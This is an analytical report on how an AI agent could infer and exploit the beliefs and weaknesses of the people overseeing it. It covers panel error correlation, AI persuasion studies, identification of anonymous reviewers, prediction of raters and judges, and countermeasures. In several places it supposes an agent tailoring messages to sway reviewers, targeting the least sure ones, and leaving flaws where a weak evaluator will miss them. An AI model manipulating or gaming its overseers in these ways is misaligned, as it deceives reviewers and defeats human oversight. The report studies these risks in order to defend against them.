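C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n members are right. If p is above one-half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one-half, the majority does worse than a single member, and its accuracy approaches zero.

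Suppose nine engineers vote on whether a program is correct. The table shows how often the majority is right in three situations.

| Situation | Each engineer is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 90% |
| In 30% of cases, all nine cast the same vote | 70% | 84% |
| The agent fits a message to each engineer, and errors stay independent | 55% | 62% |

In the second row, the engineers might all rely on the same summary in 30% of cases, and in those cases the panel is only as accurate as one engineer (70%). In the other cases it is right 90% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 90% = 84%. Adding engineers barely helps, because even a very large panel could not exceed 91%.

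In the third row, the agent has lowered each engineer's accuracy without making their errors more alike. A larger panel would help, but getting back to 90% would take about 160 engineers.

Checking how often the engineers agree would reveal the shared votes but not the fitted messages. If each engineer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, two engineers agree 58% of the time. Shared votes raise that rate to 71%, which might prompt someone to investigate. Fitted messages lower it to about 50%, so the panel would look more independent than before.

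An agent that can predict each vote may need to influence only a few people. If it expects six engineers to reject a flawed program and three to accept it, changing two votes is enough, and it can target the two engineers who are least sure. A panel is harder to exploit when its members have different weaknesses. For example, an evaluation simulator trained on the majority's verdicts gains nothing from mistakes that only a few members make.

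### Measured errors in panels of AI judges

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and sometimes take a majority vote over several verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures how strongly errors are correlated in such panels. Its measure, ρ, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the judges are always right or wrong together. The researchers drew several verdicts from the same model on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers. They found that ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

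To predict a panel's accuracy, the researchers assumed that some cases are harder than others. Each case has its own probability q that a judge gets it right, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible way to describe how probabilities vary:

q ~ Beta(α, β), where α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.7, this formula predicts that their majority will be right about 71% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. On two sets of comparisons, the formula's predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about eight points on one set and nine on the other.

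High correlations are unsurprising when every vote comes from the same model, since this resembles asking one person the same question several times. Mixing different models also produced less accurate majorities than would be expected if their votes were independent, which is more useful to know when designing a panel. These figures don't show whether human panels would do better or worse, but they do show that counting votes is a poor way to measure how much evidence a panel provides.

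### Whether knowing a person's beliefs makes persuasion stronger

The 55% in the third row of the table is an assumption. An AI could cause such a drop by tailoring its messages to each overseer only if knowing her beliefs made it considerably more persuasive.

The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In the persuasion game described in the first section, o3 did not succeed significantly more often when it was told what people knew and valued. Political messages tailored to their readers have also sometimes been only slightly more persuasive than a single generic message.

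In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several kinds of people try to change participants' views on UK policies in text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. One possible reason is that an AI can make so many arguments that it does not need to know which will work.

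The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a listener who hears more claims is more likely to hear an argument that suits her. If so, an AI could get much of the benefit of knowing her beliefs without inferring them. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were also no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so other differences between them may have affected the result.

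When an AI already makes many claims, the exact number may matter less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, instructing an AI to keep its replies short reduced the average number of claims from about 26 to 18 without detectably weakening its persuasive effect. The AI was also about as effective when participants knew it would try to persuade them.

An AI can adapt to someone during a conversation without having a profile of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 52% and 3.6 points. Part of this gain may come from answering the person's objections. But a conversation probably also contains more claims than a single message, so the comparison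 does not isolate the effect of knowing what someone thinks.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so
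- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot had the smaller effect even though it based its arguments on what each person already believed. The experiment did not include a covert chatbot without this information, so it cannot show how much the information helped.

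Suppose persuasion lowered each of the nine engineers' accuracy by as many percentage points as it moved opinion in this experiment. A drop of 1 point, from 70% to 69%, would lower the majority's accuracy from 90% to 89%. A drop of 21 points would lower it to 48%. The effect on the engineers may differ, though, because the experiment measured opinions on a policy, while the engineers are looking for errors in a program and can run the code.

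### How far these results apply to trained overseers

Some of the most reassuring results about political persuasion are much less reassuring about oversight. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions, in which people pay attention to a long text conversation, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But an overseer works in similar conditions, since she is paid to read closely an agent's account of its own work. She may also read such an account every time she reviews a program, whereas a particular economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary chatbot use.

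The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In their earlier study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign, but less for an engineer who may approve a program within minutes of reading the agent's explanation.

An overseer's main advantage is that she can often check what she is told. Participants in the political experiments were poor at judging accuracy from the conversation alone. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when AI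 systems were allowed to lie. Across experiments with 3,996 Americans, the systems could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories.

Testing a program can expose a false claim about what it does. Tests help less when the overseer has to decide whether a design is good enough or a risk is acceptable. In making those decisions, she is more like someone forming a political opinion.

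Expertise seems to give some protection, but not reliably. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people received investment advice from an AI. Self-described experienced investors felt less influenced by it, and in some analyses they also moved less toward its advice. The study detected no difference in how much personalization affected the two groups, so it gives no reason to think experts are especially resistant to personalized advice.

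Professionals may also fail to notice that something has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, were swayed as much as undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents largely denied it. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled got worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

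Poor AI advice can have a similar effect. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the share of choices that went to good treatment plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when an AI advised against them. Good and poor advice did not differ significantly in how far they shifted people's choices.

### Experts who use the same AI agent

In the most relevant experiment on trained people, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code. The specialists had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory program for farmers. To reach a recommendation, they made four decisions about the analysis, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two defensible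 options, and the agent made the best honest case for the one chosen by a coin toss. The experiment did not involve belief inference.

The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had taken a side before hearing the agent's view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When explaining their choices afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

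The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Agents that favored expansion raised the share of specialists recommending it by 17 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, though, the coin tosses for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Something unrelated to the evidence had shaped the specialists' analysis, so their predictability reflects a real loss of independence rather than the consistency of a judge who applies the same standards each time.

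Both options in this experiment were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The specialists may also have followed it to save effort rather than because it persuaded them. Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that they had no farming experience, and that people with it might have resisted more. But research experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study.

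The danger for a panel is that every member's agent may favor the same option. If each specialist independently followed the agent 86% of the time, two specialists would agree on a decision 76% of the time when their agents favored the same option, but only 24% of the time when their agents favored different ones. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that an apparent consensus among experts could therefore reflect the model's leanings. This could happen even if the agent had no information about the individual experts.

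Banning such agents would lose the improvements they made to the work. According to the same Chinese report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But better individual work does not guarantee a better panel. Suppose nine analysts working alone are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and an agent is right 85% of the time. If all nine follow the agent, each analyst's accuracy rises to 85%, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 90% to 85%.

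## Identifying reviewers and predicting raters and judges

Tailoring work to one member of a panel requires knowing something about that person. Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, but they explain their verdicts at length. Raters, who label data for AI developers, explain very little but leave a record of labels. Judges rule in public, often under their own names, so an outsider can compare a new case with the same judge's earlier ones.

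### Naming an anonymous reviewer

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to judge papers before deciding whether to accept them. In double-blind review, reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. This lets reviewers criticize a paper without fear of retaliation and keeps the authors' reputations from influencing them.

Desai and colleagues tested whether models can name reviewers. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorized them. One of the researchers, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, ran this test alone so that the others never saw the reviews. As with the Reddit comments described earlier, each model had to name the writer from only a single text.

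| Model | Reviews whose writer it named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

These scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Fable 5.2 would have scored 50.1% if an exact match were required. Picking a name at random from the list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

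A smaller private set contained 398 reviews by four of the researchers and two doctoral students. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 68% of the standard reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer weighs the other reviews of a paper. The meta-reviews were much shorter and came from only two people, so the gap may have little to do with the type of review. With only six writers, the results also depend heavily on who they were. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 66% of the standard reviews by the two most senior reviewers, but 23% of those by the other four.

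Familiarity with the writer matters because a model without a list of candidates has to recall the name from its training. Clues such as the earlier work a review cites or an unusual turn of phrase lead to a name only if the model already connects them with someone. As with the Reddit users, the model's own rating of its familiarity with a person predicted its success. Fable 5.2 named the correct writer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 out of 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

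Fable 5.2's success at identifying a reviewer correlated more strongly with how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of text (0.31) than with how many papers the person had written (0.13) or how often they had been cited (0.11). Even the name count is a weak guide, probably because nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what text their models were trained on.

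The content of a review seems to reveal the reviewer's identity more than its structure does. Fable 5.2's answers were more often right when its explanations referred to technical reasoning or earlier research, and more often wrong when they referred to the review's structure. Reviewers who cite their own papers are especially easy to identify. Among 1,559 recent public reviews from 47 journals, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of those who did not, but only 106 reviews contained such a citation.

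The ICML reviews were written before AI could easily write reviews. An AI-text detector flagged about half of the recent public reviews as AI-written, and the models identified the reviewer in only 1% to 4% of those. A reviewer could hide her identity by having an AI write her review, but the review might then not express her own opinions.

### Linking a review to the reviewer's own paper

A reviewer whom no model recognizes may still be traceable through her own work. Large conferences often require authors to review other papers, so her own may be among the submissions. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tested whether a program could find that paper from her review. Double-blind conferences don't reveal who wrote each review, so Wang and Luo took signed reviews from the publishing platform F1000 and removed the signatures. For each of the 298 reviews, the program searched candidate papers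 from the same broad field, with a median of 414 candidates.

ECHO works in two stages.

1. Compare. The program computes 46 measures of similarity between the review and each candidate paper's abstract and author response, which is the author's reply to that paper's reviewers. Most of the measures compare subject matter and a few compare writing style. The program combines them into a score Uᵢ for each candidate i.
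2. Rerank. A language model reads the review alongside each of the 20 highest-scoring candidates and rates how likely it is that the reviewer wrote that paper. The program combines this rating with the first score.

In the first stage, the weight of each measure comes from a model in which

P(paper i is the reviewer's own) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

The sum runs over all the candidates. Fitting the model means using reviews by other people to choose weights that make the correct papers as probable as possible.

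| Method | Correct paper ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Luna | 34.6% | 54.0% | 63.4% |
| The same, after an AI had heavily rewritten the reviews | 20.5% | 40.3% | 49.7% |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |

The correct paper reached the second stage for only 67.4% of reviews, so GPT-6 Astra came close to the highest possible score. When it read every candidate for 20 randomly chosen reviews, it put the correct paper in the top ten for 19 of them. That cost $228, compared with $143 for running ECHO on all 298 reviews.

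Rewriting the reviews removed much of the evidence in their style but almost none in their content. Desai and colleagues found a larger effect when they had a model disguise the style of the reviews in their small private set. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the writer of about 41% of those reviews before the rewriting and about 15% after it. Rewriting offers some protection, but a reviewer who asks for a comparison that only a specialist would think of still reveals her specialty.

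ECHO's figures may not carry over to a large conference, where there could be thousands of candidates, many of them closer in subject. Author responses there usually come from a whole team, which would make any one person's style harder to detect. Every reviewer in the test also had a paper among the candidates, which would not always be true in practice. The attack also requires reviews and submissions to be public during reviewing. Even a correct match identifies only a paper, which may have several authors whose names are still hidden.

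A review already states what the reviewer thinks of the paper, so learning her name tells the paper's authors little more about her opinion. It mainly lets them put pressure on her. Wang and Luo describe a software flaw that exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Reports of attempts to bribe, harass and intimidate reviewers followed.

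### Naming the authors of an anonymous paper

Models can also undermine double-blind review by identifying who wrote a paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors, one of whom had written it. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, picked the right author 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers who did the same task for five papers each were right 11% of the time.

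The researchers' score is a poor benchmark because they were right 11% of the time, and guessing would have been right 20% of the time. With about 100 answers, bad luck alone would rarely produce a score that low, so something about the choice of candidates may have misled them. The model did about twice as well as guessing. Its score was about four times the researchers', but that doesn't show it would do four times as well as an informed person.

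Much of the model's success came from matching topics. Its shortlist, which averaged two or three names, included the true author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, but between 51% and 62% of the time when they worked on similar problems. A reviewer who already suspects a few people in her own field would face the second, harder task.

Newer models can identify authors without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the full text of 34 new papers on language technology, and it named at least one author for 76% of them. When they asked it to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem, it included an author for 53% of papers given the title and abstract, but for only 12% given five keywords. The details of an abstract therefore reveal much more about who wrote a paper than the topic alone.

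A reviewer who learns that a famous laboratory wrote a paper may judge it more kindly. Her verdict would then depend partly on the laboratory's reputation rather than the evidence, even if the authors had done nothing to influence her.

### Predicting an individual rater's labels

Raters, also called annotators, make judgments such as whether a comment is toxic. Many researchers predict individual raters' labels to preserve minority opinions that a majority vote would discard. The same predictions could help a system infer what a particular rater will approve.

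Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of these methods, describe one common approach, which represents each text i as a list of numbers hᵢ and each rater j as another list, eⱼ:

P(label | text i, rater j) = softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ))

The model learns the function φ from past labels. The function gives each possible label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The rater's list captures regular differences between her labels and other people's, such as a tendency to call sarcasm offensive. The list need not include her age or gender, which often fail to predict how an individual will label a text.

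No single figure sums up how accurate these predictions are, because studies use different tasks and measures. According to research that Xu and Jurgens cite, raters contradict themselves about 25% of the time, which limits how accurately a model can predict their answers.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on where prediction fails. It tested 15 algorithms on 46 collections of labels and found that predictions were worse for raters who disagreed more often with others who had labeled the same texts. On a scale from 0 to 100, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 250 to the average squared error. If predictions for a typical rater missed by 20 points, they would miss by about 25 for a rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher.

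The number of texts a rater had labeled made no significant difference. A rater who shares the majority's opinions may be easy to predict from other people's labels, so keeping her labels secret would not protect her much. But the study was correlational and did not test what happens when someone withholds labels. The researchers also left out large language models, which had been expensive and no more accurate in early trials.

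The raters who are hardest to predict may also be the most valuable members of a panel, if they disagree because they notice what others miss. But some may be careless, and the study's measure of disagreement does not distinguish between the two groups.

Predicting a group's average opinion is easier. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with labels from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

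This is less impressive than it sounds, because a few labels give a poor estimate of a group's average. Suppose 70% of a group would call a comment toxic. One member's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, so using it to estimate the group's figure gives an average squared error of 0.21. Averaging five members' answers reduces the error to 0.042. A model that answered 50% would be off by 20 points, a squared error of 0.04, which is slightly better than the five members. Even a model given the exact figure of 70% could correctly predict any one member's answer only 70% of the time.

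Still, a system may need only an estimate of the group's beliefs to win approval from a large pool of raters, because training often combines many people's judgments.

### Predicting an individual judge

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tested whether knowing who the judge was helps predict a verdict, which it would not if the law alone determined the outcome. The study used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law lists factors for judges to consider in these cases but does not specify how to weigh them.

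A language model extracted facts from each ruling, such as what each parent had asked for and whether there was a history of abuse. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The best single-judge model had a macro F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, though the general model was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings as any single-judge model.

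That comparison favors the single-judge models, because it picks the best of 13. The models were also tested on different cases. The general model's test set had 2,376 rulings, but the single-judge sets had between 62 and 165, so a few lucky predictions could noticeably change a single-judge model's score. For one type of algorithm, four single-judge models scored below the general model in the first set of results and two did in the second. The model for one judge, whom Zambrano calls Hauynes, moved from last in the first set to third in the second, after a change in how the training data balanced the three outcomes.

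Forecasting a case is also difficult because the facts come from the text of the ruling, which the court wrote after deciding. A judge who has decided in favor of the mother may describe the father as less involved with the child. Zambrano chose facts that the parties could have known beforehand, but checked only the extracted outcomes against human annotations, not the extracted facts.

Applying one judge's model to another judge's cases would give better evidence that judges differ. Zambrano reports that the patterns did not transfer between judges, which suggests that the models had learned something particular to each judge. Zambrano also describes an earlier study in which the judges' surnames alone predicted outcomes with 65% accuracy.

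Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tried to predict decisions from a judge's general beliefs about law. They had models read a US Supreme Court justice's past opinions and answer 14 questions, such as whether the justice follows the text of a law or its purpose. They averaged the answers to form a profile. They then gave the models the profile, without the justice's name, and the facts of a new case, and had them predict how the justice would answer the case's main legal question.

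Each of the 110 test cases had one majority opinion and one dissent, with opposite answers. Without a profile, a model had no information about which justice it was predicting, so it scored exactly 50%. With a profile, ten models averaged 61.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%.

| Whose answer the models predicted | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the majority opinion | 90.9% | 82.9% |
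| The author of the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |

The models gave the Court's answer about nine times in ten in the first column, which suggests that they had memorized the outcomes of many of these cases. Adding the profile often corrected the answer when the justice had dissented, but the models were still wrong about most dissenters. Memorization could also have affected the results with profiles, so cases decided after the models' training would make a cleaner test. Political leaning does not explain the whole gain, because the models still scored about 10 percentage points above 50% without the question closest to it.

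A real litigant would know the justice's name and could study her past votes on similar questions. The experiment shows that models can make some use of a judge's philosophy, but not how well a determined party could predict her vote.

### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019, France became the first country to ban research on the behavior of individual judges, according to Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019). The law forbids anyone to reuse judges' identity data with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and, according to Zambrano, a €300,000 fine.

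The ban followed a dispute over asylum cases. In 2016, Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis showing that some judges rejected almost every request while others rejected very few. Courts assigned the cases at random, so differences between applicants were unlikely to explain the gap. Benesty also set up a website where the public could compare judges, and many judges objected.

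Judges argued that publishing statistics under their names pressured them to move toward the average, which interfered with their independence. This concern is reasonable, since a judge who grants a request because her rejection rate looks high is responding to something other than the evidence. Named statistics could also help a party with some choice of court pick a sympathetic judge.

Verfassungsblog objects that the ban shields judges from legitimate scrutiny. If the outcome of an asylum claim depends on who hears it, the public has an interest in knowing, and hiding the difference doesn't help applicants. It accepts that judges need protection from harassment, but argues that a blanket ban restricts free expression disproportionately. The ban's wording is broad enough to cover both commercial prediction and traditional legal scholarship that links a doctrine to a particular judge.

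The ban also does little to prevent prediction. A law firm that has appeared before a judge for years can probably anticipate her decisions without a database, while someone going to court for the first time cannot. Banning public comparisons may therefore preserve the advantage of experienced litigants.

Zambrano complied by replacing the judges' names with French dictionary words and keeping the real names separate from the outcomes. The study could therefore show how much judges differ without naming them. But the paper lists each judge's city, years of activity and number of cases. Someone with access to the rulings could probably match these details to a name.

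The ban was still in force in 2025, when Zambrano designed the study around it, though it is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used it. In June 2026, the National Assembly considered going further with Article 10 of a criminal justice bill, which would have removed the names of judges, prosecutors and court clerks from all rulings released as open data. *Amendement N° CL130* (Thiébault-Martinez, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) proposed extending the ban on profiling to lawyers, but it lapsed. The Assembly then deleted the whole article by adopting *Amendement N°26* from K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), who argued that open access to court decisions serves the public interest. The vote left the 2019 ban unchanged.

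## Protective measures and the law

France's ban on profiling judges does not make profiling them difficult. Other measures try to keep inferences about an overseer's beliefs from influencing her verdict. Some hide the evidence of what she believes, some stop the party being judged from adapting to her, and some limit how much that adaptation can affect her decision. The best-tested measures hide evidence, but the tests usually check whether an attacker can still recover someone's identity or personal attributes, not their beliefs.

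### Rewriting text to remove clues

A writer can defend against an attribute inference attack by changing the text before posting it. Yan and colleagues automated this with a method called TRACE.

1. Find the revealing words. A small open model reads the text, followed by a question about an attribute such as the writer's location. TRACE records how much attention the model gives each word just before it answers, and lists the words with the highest scores.
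2. Explain the inference. Another model guesses the attribute and sets out its reasoning step by step.
3. Rewrite. A model uses the word list and the reasoning to change the revealing passages. TRACE then attacks the new version and repeats the process.

In the comment about turning 30 quoted earlier, TRACE would probably replace "driving them around" with something that does not suggest a taxi.

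TRACE, which has GPT-4o rewrite comments with the help of a word list and step-by-step reasoning, cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses from 68.4% to 23.8% on one set of invented comments. An earlier method without those two features did nearly as well, cutting accuracy to 26.3%. TRACE had a clearer advantage on SynthPAI, where it cut Gemini's accuracy from 67.5% to 34.7% and the earlier method cut it to 43.9%. A current model might guess more accurately from the same rewritten text.

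Rewriting protects some attributes better than others. When Llama 2 was the attacker, its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 6.9% for location but only from 51.3% to 41.3% for income. For gender it fell from 79.3% to 52.8%, which is little better than guessing.

Yan and colleagues also tried to make the attacker's model refuse to answer. Their program adds a string of text to the end of a post and randomly changes parts of the string. It keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I" and then a word such as "cannot". This cut the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 53.7% to 1.7%. But an attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random. With such guesses included, the attacker succeeded 14.1% of the time, not far below the 20.2% for rewriting alone.

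The program needs access to the model's output probabilities, so the researchers did not test the added string against GPT-4o or Gemini. Strings designed for one open model also worked on several others, but an attacker who noticed the odd text at the end of a post could delete it.

Rewriting also makes texts worse for readers. An AI judge scored TRACE's texts between 81 and 87 out of 100 for meaning, readability and freedom from invented details, compared with 88 to 92 for the earlier method.

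An overseer often cannot give feedback without revealing what she believes. A reviewer can remove hints about where she lives from her comments, but she cannot point out a faulty loop without revealing that she noticed it. Rewriting is more useful for hiding her identity, so that nobody can look up her published opinions, but it works only partly, as with the disguised peer reviews in the previous section. Desai and colleagues add that models rarely refuse to name an author, and that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

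AI rewriting can also cause a new problem for the writer, because it can be detected. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized AI prose in 81% of texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, and it correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of them. A reviewer who uses AI to hide her identity might therefore get into trouble at a conference that bans AI-written reviews, even though the opinions are her own.

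### Blurring and withholding gaze data

*Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) describes how to alter eye-movement recordings so that an app can use them without recognizing the person. A program compresses each short stretch of the recording into 32 numbers, adds random noise to them, and rebuilds the recording from the result. The compression keeps the general path of the eyes but loses much of the detail that distinguishes one person from another.

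The researchers tested the alteration on eye-movement recordings of 105 people following a dot on a screen. To measure how much it reduced the data's usefulness, they also predicted where each person would look 60 milliseconds later, which is useful for headsets that draw only that area in fine detail.

| Recording | People correctly identified | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 1.82° |
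| Compressed and rebuilt | 34.3% | 1.17° |
| With moderate noise | 14.3% | 1.33° |
| With more noise | 10.5% | 1.41° |

Guessing would identify about 1% of people. The researchers retrained the identification program on each altered version, so its failures were not merely due to unfamiliar data. Predictions improved on average. They became slightly worse while the eyes were still, but the largest errors, during quick eye movements, shrank. Some identifying information remained, perhaps because the method changes the gaze's position but not its timing.

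These results provide little evidence about whether beliefs can be hidden. The strongest setting moved the gaze by about one degree, or roughly a centimeter on a screen 60 centimeters away. That could hide which word a reviewer was reading, but probably not that she had gone back twice to the same loop. Some methods deliberately preserve signs of knowledge. Bozkir and colleagues describe one that hides a person's identity and gender while keeping the recording useful for classifying expertise.

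A failed attack is also weaker evidence of privacy than a mathematical guarantee. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, draw this distinction about their own tests of how much identity leaks from gaze systems. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the released result. But Bozkir and colleagues note that the standard methods are vulnerable when data points are correlated, as successive gaze positions are. Later methods account for this correlation but add considerable noise.

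Headset makers can instead limit what apps receive. The Meta Quest Pro and Varjo XR-4 can give apps detailed gaze data, while the Samsung Galaxy XR has separate permissions for coarse and fine data. A Galaxy XR app needs the fine permission to draw in detail only the area the user is looking at, so refusing it reduces performance. Maynard and colleagues warn that coarse data can still reveal which objects hold a person's attention. Their attack, described earlier, needed no gaze permission.

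### Keeping the overseer's activity from the party being judged

The software that overseers use may record which files they open, how long they spend on each and what they ask. An organization could stop collecting these records or keep them away from the AI system under review.

How much hiding these records would help depends on what the system could predict without them. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, using reading times was only slightly more useful to the agent than always predicting that the reviewer would miss a flaw. A record that she never opened a file is much stronger evidence, so it is probably the most important thing to hide.

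Deleting the records would make the reviewer less accountable, because nobody could later check whether she had read the program before approving it. Storing them where her manager can see them but the agent cannot would avoid this problem. The people who train the agent would also have to leave the records out of its training data.

Her comments are harder to withhold, because the agent needs them to improve its work. She could send them all at the end of the review, so that the agent could not use her early questions to guess what she had missed and revise the program before she finished. But both sides would then lose the back-and-forth that helps them clear up misunderstandings. The gaze and code-review experiments described earlier did not test any of these arrangements, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

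### Hiding and rotating evaluators

Even if a party can infer an evaluator's weaknesses, the people running the evaluation can keep it from knowing whether she will judge a particular piece of work. Like rotation, this helps only when the evaluators have different weaknesses, and it sometimes makes matters worse.

Suppose three evaluators each judge a third of an agent's programs, all of which start with a timing flaw. Evaluator A catches 10% of these flaws, B catches 80% and C catches 90%. The agent earns a reward R for an approved program and nothing for a rejected one. Repairing the flaw costs the agent c and guarantees approval. If q is the chance that the evaluator catches the flaw, leaving it in pays off when:

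(1 − q) × R > R − c, which simplifies to c > q × R

An agent uses the evaluator's own q (0.1, 0.8 or 0.9) if it knows who she is, and the average, 0.6, if it does not. The table shows the share of all programs that are approved with the flaw still in them.

| Cost of the repair | The agent knows who will judge | The agent does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05R | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5R | 30% | 0% |
| 0.7R | 30% | 40% |
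| 0.95R | 40% | 40% |

At a repair cost of 0.5R, an agent that knows who will judge each program leaves the flaw only in the programs A will judge, and A misses 90% of those flaws. Hiding the evaluator's identity makes the agent repair every program. At a repair cost of 0.7R, hiding it makes the agent leave the flaw in every program, because an average risk of 60% is too low to justify the repair. If the agent had known the evaluator, it would have repaired the programs B and C would judge. An organization can avoid this by increasing the penalty for rejection or improving its weakest evaluators.

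During training, hiding the evaluator from a model stops it from gaining by exploiting predictable errors only if honest answers earn more reward on average across the whole pool of evaluators. In Harris and colleagues' addition test, the model kept agreeing with wrong answers when it could not tell which evaluators rewarded agreement. Developers also cannot hide an evaluator from a model and describe her to it in the same training example.

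Keeping a reviewer's name secret may not conceal her identity, since models can recognize some reviewers from their writing. Returning comments on a standard form would reveal less, but it would also leave out details that the author could use. Rotating reviewers has a drawback too, because each new reviewer has to learn how the program works.

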